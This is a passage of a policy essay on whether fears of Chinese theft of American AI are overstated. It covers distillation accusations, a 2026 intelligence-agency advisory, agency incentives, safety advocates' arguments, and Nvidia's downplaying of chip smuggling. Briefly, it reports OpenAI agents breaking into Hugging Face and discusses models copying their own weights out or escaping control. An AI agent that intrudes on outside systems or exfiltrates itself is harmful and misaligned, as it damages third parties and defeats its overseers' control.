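RAND wrote in 2024 that its security levels were for information and did not by themselves imply how secure a developer should be. Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The 2024 research supports his view that current defences fall short of that level, but he needs a separate argument that reaching it is worth the cost. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a level 5 standard for AI data centres.

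In July, RAND extended the scale from weights to know-how, such as a better way of training a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways such know-how can leak. The experts consulted considered leaks through people highly feasible even for weak attackers. An employee can reveal an idea in conversation but can't pass on a file of several terabytes that way. The evidence again came largely from expert opinion, this time from 20 people. The funding statement is better than in 2024, with a link to a full list of donors and an assurance that they did not influence the findings.

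Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argued that stolen ideas could help an adversary overcome a shortage of chips, though they took no position on which ideas developers should keep secret. They used DeepSeek as an example because it had built competitive models with much less computing power than American companies used. They credited this partly to better techniques, including distillation. The example shows how valuable good techniques are, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek stole any.

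### Two institutes on distillation

In 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies treated distillation as theft in its brief on OpenAI's letter to Congress, while Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more restrained on the subject in her Senate testimony.

Funding doesn't explain the difference between FDD and CSET very well. FDD keeps its donors secret. CSET has reportedly taken millions from Open Philanthropy, which critics say is close to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that made the most prominent accusations. If donors decided what CSET's experts said, Toner should have been at least as keen as FDD to call distillation theft.

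For evidence, FDD relied on one company's complaint about a competitor, while Toner relied on an explanation of how distillation works, which an engineer with no stake in either institute could check.

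## What security and intelligence agencies gain

Intelligence agencies have secret evidence and legal powers, which think tanks lack. When the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warns about Chinese theft, people tend to assume that it knows more than it can reveal. They may be right, but they can't check, and Congress funds the FBI to catch Chinese spies.

### Money, duties and authority

The simplest account is that an agency could gain a larger budget and a broader mandate (the work the law gives it to do). Agencies compete for both, and legislators usually know less about a threat than the officials who want money to fight it. If Congress accepts that Chinese spies are after American AI, it may pay for more FBI agents. It may also give a new role in protecting private companies to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's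 most sensitive networks.

But the job may go to a different agency from the one that gives the warning. A new duty can also come without funding, so staff have to drop other work. And an agency could easily fail to protect private companies' servers from the world's best hackers, so some officials might prefer not to have the job.

Drawing largely on European policing and immigration control, Didier Bigo argued that security professionals gain authority by defining what people should fear. This gain doesn't depend on budgets. Police and intelligence officers claim knowledge of threats that outsiders don't have, partly because much of it is secret. They can then bring the authority they earned by catching spies to a new subject, where they may have much less expertise.

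Distillation is a good example, because the dispute over it is partly about how customers use a commercial service. If the NSA treats distillation as hostile activity, other people probably will too. But Bigo's idea is hard to test, because an agency would also gain authority by correctly identifying a threat.

### Reasons to warn and reasons to keep quiet

Officials may exaggerate a threat even if they want nothing for their agency. They may have to explain to Congress why they failed to warn of a real theft, but they will probably suffer little for warning of one that never happens.

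Agencies also have reasons to keep quiet about Chinese theft. Suppose the NSA learned from intercepted messages that a Chinese company had copied an American developer's weights. If it announced this, the company would change how it communicated, and the NSA would lose its source. People would also ask why the government hadn't prevented the theft. The FBI leads the effort to catch foreign spies inside the United States, so a successful theft would partly be its failure.

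Agencies can speak most easily about a threat that a company has already made public, such as distillation, because doing so doesn't reveal a source or embarrass an official. They have said nothing publicly about stolen weights, which could mean that they know of no theft, or that they know of one and are protecting a source.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The agencies' most detailed public statement about the copying of American AI is their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. The three agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American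 models since at least late 2024.

A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than an English word. In February, Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three of the six companies. If the average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, those alone would total more than 16 billion tokens. The agencies' total is so imprecise that it adds almost nothing to what Anthropic had published seven months earlier.

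The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work rather than a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3, the model beneath R1. This comparison understates what distillation can contribute, because developers use much less data in the later stages of training, where a worked solution from Claude can teach a model far more than an ordinary web page. Distillation could be the core of a company's work on reasoning, for example, and still contribute little to the rest of the model. The agencies' total doesn't show how much the companies depend on distillation, and Toner had told senators that it was unlikely to be even the main reason for Chinese progress.

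The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred Beijing's awareness and gave no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies thought Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

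Accusing Chinese officials of knowing that researchers in China use American models is a weak charge. Reuters found that the researchers have described this use in published papers, so an official in Beijing could learn about it by reading them.

Journalists made the accusation sound stronger. The agencies accused companies in their title and wrote in their executive summary about "extraction" and broken terms of use, but never about theft. CyberScoop and Defense One both accused China in their headlines, the latter with *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). People who read only the headlines would reasonably conclude that the NSA had caught the Chinese state stealing.

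### Where the evidence came from

The agencies listed which American models several of the companies had used and which abilities those companies wanted. The lists don't include the account records, intercepted messages or company documents that might support them, and some entries are odd.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. Neither could have helped to train the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 later in 2025, so the agencies may have meant those and got the dates wrong.

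Moonshot's list of 18 models has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so nobody needed a false account to learn from it. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though they are the same Google model. These problems suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, and that the NSA's name on them shouldn't add much confidence in the details. They don't suggest that the campaigns didn't happen.

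At least part of the advisory seems to rely on company data. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks running tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once, and Anthropic had described a network of more than 20,000 accounts in February. The agencies also repeated Anthropic's finding that MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours. If the agencies took these points from Anthropic, the advisory doesn't independently confirm them.

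Other claims must have come from elsewhere, since Anthropic's February post doesn't mention StepFun or Zhipu. Help Net Security reported that the agencies accused Zhipu of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. OpenAI or Anthropic could have supplied that information from later records, but a developer sees only the questions, accounts and payments, not which Chinese model its answers were used to train.

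The agencies wrote that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They could have learned this by gathering intelligence inside Moonshot, which is the kind of work the NSA does. They could also have inferred it from timing, as Anthropic did when it matched MiniMax's traffic to that company's public product plans. They don't say which in the passage on Moonshot. The White House was just as vague in its April memorandum, where it stated that the government "has information indicating" distillation campaigns (quoted by PC Gamer from the Financial Times).

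The order of events does not fit Bigo's account well. The companies made their accusations before the White House did, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted, and the agencies came last. SecureWorld adds that the agencies referred to two White House memoranda, one of them specifically about distillation, and reads the advisory as part of a wider push by the administration. So the security professionals took this fear over from companies and politicians and gave it their authority, rather than defining it themselves.

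### Protecting an American lead

In their summary, the agencies said the danger threatened "U.S. technological leadership". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, similarly urged companies to stop campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. In securitization theory, the referent object is the thing said to need protection, which here is America's lead over China in AI.

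Anthropic put more weight on physical danger in its own post. It warned that distilled models would lack safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use them for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A lead in AI may matter to national security for the same reasons, but the agencies wrote in their summary about Chinese companies saving time and money and didn't make that argument.

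The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it left out the true cost of distilled data. SecureWorld notes that they gave no independent calculation. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A spy agency has no obvious need to correct the figure, but investors in American AI had good reason to want it corrected.

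China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security", according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry was defending Chinese companies and is no more neutral than the FBI, but this criticism fits the agencies' own wording.

### The figure of 600 billion dollars

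Warnings about Chinese theft often cite very large losses. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, cites an FBI estimate that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies "nearly $600 billion annually". The article uses the figure while arguing that the government should help developers protect unreleased models.

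In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by former officials and executives, estimated that counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. It called China the main offender, but the estimate covered offenders worldwide. The FBI later printed the same range in a brochure warning companies about China, which is probably why the FBI got credit for the estimate.

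Most of the total is for trade secret theft, and nobody had counted the thefts. The commission used an earlier estimate by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit CREATe.org that trade secret theft costs advanced economies 1 to 3 percent of their output. For an American economy of about $18 trillion, this gives $180 billion to $540 billion. PwC and CREATe.org based these percentages partly on comparisons with other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and corruption.

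People who repeated the estimate gave only the top of its range and blamed China for theft committed by everyone. They described counterfeit handbags and pirated software as "corporate espionage". They also attributed a private group's rough calculation to the FBI, so readers could reasonably assume that the FBI had investigated the losses.

Chinese theft could still have an enormous cost, but this figure doesn't measure it. The figure is even less useful for AI, because the commission published it five years before ChatGPT was released.

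### Whether AI security has brought money or powers

There is no clear public evidence that warnings about Chinese AI theft have brought any of the three agencies more money. The annual defence act for 2026 authorised billions of dollars for the cybersecurity work of defence and intelligence agencies, including about $73 million for the military's Cyber Command, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). That money was for cyber work in general, so it is hard to link to the warnings. The act also only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The NSA's budget is secret, so it could have received money for AI security without the public finding out.

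There is better evidence that the agencies have gained duties. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, and Congress wrote it into law in the defence act for 2025, according to the legal website Lawfare. The 2026 act then gave the NSA a task that follows directly from the fear of theft. Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) summarises it as writing guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states. The NSA must also identify vulnerabilities and work with outside organisations, but the section gives it no power to make developers follow the guidance. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, would give the centre additional functions.

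Agencies have also gained better access to developers. In June the White House told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). An executive order that month set up a voluntary programme for the government to examine powerful models before wider release. By August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This access is valuable to the agencies even without extra money, because they can learn early what a model can do and perhaps use it themselves.

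The table below lists the most relevant law and three proposals from autumn 2026. Details of the proposals come from The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

| Measure | Status | What an agency would get | Main concern |
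|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6601 | Law since December 2025 | NSA: a duty to write guidance | Theft and sabotage by other states |
| S. 5601 | Senate bill | Pentagon: regular security reports from its largest AI suppliers | Theft and disloyal employees |
| American AI Security Act | House bill | NSA: review of models before release | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| BRIDGE AI Act | House bill | CISA: a trial scheme for recruiting AI specialists | Attacks that use AI |

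S. 5601 relies on the theft argument more than the other two proposals do. Its Republican sponsor, Jim Banks, said adversaries were working "to steal our most sensitive technology". The bill would require suppliers to report how they prevent theft of model weights, and to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk. The Pentagon would gain information and some leverage over its contractors, but the bill wouldn't give those powers to the agencies that signed the September advisory.

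CISA is a poor example of an agency that has gained funding from fear. It lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and in November 2026 senators were still trying to protect its staffing while proposing a budget of about $2.68 billion. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued for more resources so that CISA could help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids, which need protection whether or not anyone steals an American model.

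Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA much more power than any of the other measures. Developers would have to hand over their most capable models for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. They could generally release a model only after following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The bill would make the NSA something close to a licensing authority for frontier AI, but the case for it rests on what the models could help people do and depends little on China's copying of them.

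## AI safety advocates who use the theft argument to win security requirements

AI safety advocates worry mainly that an advanced system will escape human control or help somebody kill a great many people, which they see as a danger to humanity rather than to one country. Although Chinese spying is not their main concern, warning about it could help them win a rule that makes developers protect their model weights and gain more time before AI becomes too powerful to control.

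### How a warning about spies could make AI safer

An official who dismisses rogue AI as science fiction will still accept that Chinese spies steal technology. If the measures that keep spies out also make AI safer, an advocate can win those measures without changing the official's mind about rogue AI. But the official may adopt only the measures that best hinder China.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that governments would step in once AI mastered hacking, whatever advocates said. Some regulation might therefore already exist by the time AI could help make biological weapons. He thought fear of AI hacking would also hurt people who want to pause AI, because no government would let China's automated hackers get ahead.

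Better security also has benefits that don't depend on China. Defences that can stop the Chinese state will stop most criminals and terrorists too. They may also help contain the model, since limits on outgoing data that hinder a spy would also hinder a model trying to copy its weights to outside computers. But secure weights don't prevent every kind of escape. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was still running them, so even perfect weight security would not have prevented the break-in.

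The most ambitious argument is that protecting America's lead would give developers the time they need to study a dangerous model before they build a better one. They won't take that time if a rival would overtake them meanwhile, but a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be more careful. A thief who copies the best model wipes out much of that lead, so anyone who wants American developers to slow down should want them to guard their model weights.

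Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that making sure its own systems were safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile. He was counting on export controls to create the lead, and his argument did not involve theft.

### How much time a lead buys

In Amodei's example, a quarter of the lead goes to caution. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind, and a quarter of that is about seven weeks. Anthropic hopes for a longer lead. Its paper on what 2028 might look like describes one future in which America defends its advantage, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* gives the resulting lead as 12 to 24 months. A quarter of that would allow three to six months of caution. In this scenario the lead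 comes mainly from closing gaps in the chip controls and cracking down on distillation.

However, a lead over China doesn't make anyone slow down. American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a company that pauses may lose its customers to an American rival long before a Chinese company catches up. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), in the same autumn that Anthropic put off training its next model.

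ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the argument more support. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American ones closely. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

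A spy, though, can steal a model before its release. The article counts stolen weights among the ways Chinese companies could keep up, and a longer delay gives a thief more time to take a model that nobody outside its developer has. A stolen model also stays valuable for longer if its developer is slow to build the next one. People who want to slow down should therefore worry about theft even more than people who want to race.

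### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of China stealing a model's weights is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario of how AI might come to outdo people at every kind of work. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, starts 2026 at level 2 on RAND's security scale and reaches level 3 by the middle of the year. Its main Chinese competitor is about six months behind. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of its research, and officials add security requirements to its defence contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model's weights. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security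 team, and the president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese company, which do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

"AI 2027" says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims for accuracy. Its writers say they wrote the story one period at a time, without working toward a particular ending, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It seems to be an honest attempt at forecasting, but readers can still easily take it as a case for imposing security requirements sooner.

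Parts of the background in *AI 2027* have held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at or just below security level 3 in December 2026, and the scenario's estimate of China's lag was about right. This gives the forecast some credibility, but the theft is still a guess, and *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less certain after 2026. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 again in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario on the blog of Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, but repeating the idea doesn't make it more likely.

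### The case against the strictest security

Some safety advocates don't think developers should try to keep the Chinese state out. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls security that could withstand a superpower "implausible" and recommends that developers guard against well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders instead.

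Their practical reason is that the strictest security could take years and would damage the companies. They wrote that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Forcing these researchers out would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated.

They also had a strategic reason, a theory of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In this theory, a state that fears a rival is about to build AI powerful enough to dominate it will sabotage the project, probably by hacking but in the extreme case with missiles. If every state understands this, none will dare to build such AI. Deterrence works only while each side can sabotage the other's projects. Beijing might see an impenetrable American laboratory as a bid for dominance and be more likely to attack.

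They listed the theft of weights among the milder attacks, alongside secretly sabotaging a training run. But a successful theft leaves both countries with the dangerous model, while successful sabotage means neither has it. If Beijing expects to be able to steal an American model, it has a reason to let the Americans finish it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors were less worried about Chinese theft than about somebody publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists could then download it. They therefore wanted governments to require penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, and companies to have more freedom to vet their staff. Their paper shows that advocates can ask for security requirements without relying on the argument about Chinese theft.

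### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that a more capable group of agents could repeat the attack on Hugging Face on a catastrophic scale within 6 to 12 months. Neither reason was about China. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

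China mattered to the plan because Amodei wanted to slow down without losing America's lead. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). So he also wanted chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes. Protection against theft was a supporting measure to make a slowdown less risky for the United States.

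Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China carried on, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. In Bauschard's view, Amodei would need to say what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These are fair questions, and they also matter for security policy, because if a lead of a few months is worth little, China would gain little from a theft that closed it.

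Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Slowing every developer could help the company stay ahead.

But Amodei has also accepted some of the burden. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to harden the security around its weights, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. His willingness to delay his own company first suggests that he wasn't only trying to hold back competitors. Anthropic may still benefit from looking careful, and outsiders can't yet tell how much safer the weights will be.

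### Conviction and tactics

The best evidence that advocates chose the theft argument for its effect would be a statement saying so, such as a memo advising colleagues to talk about spies because officials don't take rogue AI seriously. Andreessen said something similar about his own conversations in Washington, but no safety advocate is known to have made such a statement about theft.

The closest evidence that safety advocates use the theft argument as a tactic is a debate about political allies. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described disagreement within effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. Some doubted whether safety advocates should talk to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson or Senator Bernie Sanders, or try to build a mass movement. So advocates do think about how to reach an audience, and some worry about the drawbacks. Sun didn't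 mention Chinese theft, but people who planned such a tactic would have good reason not to discuss it in public.

Amodei probably means what he says about China. In July 2026 he called the risk that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI his "primary concern", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He also listed misuse and loss of control, but if that was his order of priorities, he did not need to adopt the China argument from others.

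Amodei's company changes its emphasis for different audiences. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the one point to remember was that access to chips mattered most to whether the Chinese Communist Party could close the gap. Nine months later, in his essay for the general public, Amodei based the case for slowing down on the dangers of AI itself. This is ordinary tailoring, since senators on that committee expect to hear about foreign countries.

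### The danger of feeding a race

An advocate who convinces an official that China is trying to steal American AI hopes the official will require companies to secure their model weights. The official may instead decide that America must build faster and that any rule slowing it down helps China. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by encouraging people to neglect safety and making cooperation harder.

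The response to Amodei's essay fits this warning. President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. David Sacks had already argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. All three accepted that China was a dangerous competitor but drew the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. They might well have opposed a slowdown anyway, so their reaction doesn't prove that safety advocates' warnings made the race worse.

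Advocates can answer that the rivalry exists whether or not they mention it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who say China will jump ahead if America slows down are "absolutely correct", and he wanted a plan that allowed for this. But some people who share his fears dislike how he talks about the rivalry. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator thezvi supported export controls but doubted that an "aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. thezvi added in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own effort to stay in front leads others to race.

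The argument could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. The New Indian Express supports this objection with a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The country behind stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chips are cut off. If the model is right, showing Beijing evidence of what went wrong at Hugging Face could do more good than another chip control. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing such evidence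 with Beijing.

Later that September, the two governments did reach a small agreement, setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Harsh words about China evidently don't rule out cooperation, although a hotline requires much less of either side than a limit on AI development would.

Much of Beijing's anger is about chips, and advocates could ask for better security without asking for chip controls. China loses nothing it has a right to when an American company protects its own servers. Under Hendrycks's theory, very strong protection might still alarm Beijing, but ordinary improvements should provoke it much less than an export ban.

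Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, raised a different objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that talk of a race and of existential risk helps get unreliable AI into military use. They contrasted this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate how dangerous a technology was and let society decide, through elected representatives and regulators, how much danger to accept. Khlaaf and West argued that AI companies and safety organisations were now making both judgements. These organisations compare AI to nuclear weapons, but Khlaaf and West argued that they had abandoned the safety standards developed in the nuclear age.

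The charge that these advocates lower safety standards is too broad. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in weapons that kill without human control, partly because he thought it was too unreliable, and the refusal seriously hurt his company. Demanding that model weights be secured also raises a standard. Still, an official who believes that China will soon have powerful military AI has a reason to accept less testing, and safety advocates who encourage that belief can't control how the official acts on it.

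### What the advocates have won

California's SB 53, the clearest American rule on protecting weights, has little to do with fear of China. It became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the dangers and did not single out any country. The law sets no minimum level of security, but developers must follow what they publish.

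In July 2026, members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it would essentially turn the approach of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act into federal law, while permanently overriding the states. States might then be unable to pass stricter rules for protecting weights.

The theft argument is much more prominent in federal defence legislation. But Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act only calls for guidance, and S. 5601, which would bind the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, was still a bill in autumn 2026.

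So far, fear of catastrophe has led one state, California, to impose a binding duty, while fear of foreign theft has led to federal advice. These laws are too few to show which argument works better, especially since Congress, unlike California's legislature, is responsible for dealing with foreign spies. It is also unclear whether safety advocates influenced Section 6601, because the NSA had already been working on AI security for two years when Congress passed it.

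## Who gains from playing the threat down

Some people gain when officials worry less about China, and their claims need the same checks as the warnings. The richest of them run Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models.

People who fear Chinese AI often want to restrict chip sales, which gives Nvidia a reason to play down the threat. It has no obvious reason to deny that Chinese spies want Anthropic's weights, but it has played down two related dangers, that smugglers take its chips to China and that the Chinese military would benefit from having them. Smuggled chips are bought rather than stolen, but anyone who stole a model's weights would need chips to run it.

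### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia said the Trump administration's April 2025 restrictions on sales of its H20 chip would cost it $5.5 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*. The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* reports that Huang, who had once considered government affairs trivial, now travelled with Trump, testified to Congress and courted allies in the White House. In July he told Trump in the Oval Office that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving China to its own chipmakers was a grave mistake. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 again.

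Nvidia attributed 9 percent of its sales to customers based in China in its 2025 filings, according to Lepore's *Nvidia accused of selling chips to Chinese-owned US firms*. It has since stopped publishing the regional breakdown. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 9 percent of which would be more than $10 billion. But the company is doing well without this money. Its revenue had doubled in a year, and its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no Chinese sales of data-centre computing, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. The government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies by May 2026, though approved shipments don't necessarily become sales.

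Nvidia may also depend on Chinese demand that reaches it through other countries. The investment firm Culper Research claimed in May 2026 that more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue was still connected to China, through smuggling and middlemen in Southeast Asia. Culper also had a large stake in being believed. It had bet that Nvidia's shares would fall, and they had fallen about 25 percent by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Nvidia has a significant China problem’*.

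Huang's main argument, that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei, can be partly checked. Huawei could supply only 8 percent of the chips that DeepSeek's founder wanted, so it could not replace Nvidia in 2026. The restrictions may still make Huawei a stronger competitor over ten years, but nobody can check that yet. According to Sims, in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*, Huang also said that China's military wouldn't need American technology. That is plausible for small models that run on cheap hardware, but much less plausible for a model like Mythos.

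### "Tall tales" about smuggling

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic called for more money to enforce the chip controls. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* quotes Anthropic's claim that China had "sophisticated smuggling operations", with documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic also said smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Fortune reported that an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics.

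Nvidia was wrong to call Anthropic's two smuggling stories tall tales. TechSpot reported that Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 who had 70 high-end display cards and 617 pounds of lobsters, and that a woman tried to enter China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly. But Anthropic had chosen colourful examples that are weak evidence about AI, because Intel's processors aren't Nvidia's AI chips and 70 cards would be no use to a frontier developer.

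For years Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He once pointed out that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. That is true but irrelevant, because smugglers send servers through companies in third countries. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in Business Standard, also gives the defence that Nvidia may have had no verified evidence of smuggling and can't track every product after sale.

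On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He conceded little, because criminal charges had by then made the old denial almost impossible to maintain. His statement is therefore less convincing than it usually is when people admit something that hurts them.

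The amount of smuggling is much less certain. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate as 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 290,000 is more than Liang Wenfeng said he needed to train a frontier model, although his figure was for Huawei chips and Epoch's was for Nvidia chips.

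Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that the pattern of a model's random starting weights depends on the type of chip that generates them, and that traces of the pattern survive training. He says the newest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group carry the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. The weights are public, so other researchers can test his claim. But the pattern doesn't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them legally in Malaysia.

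### Megaspeed

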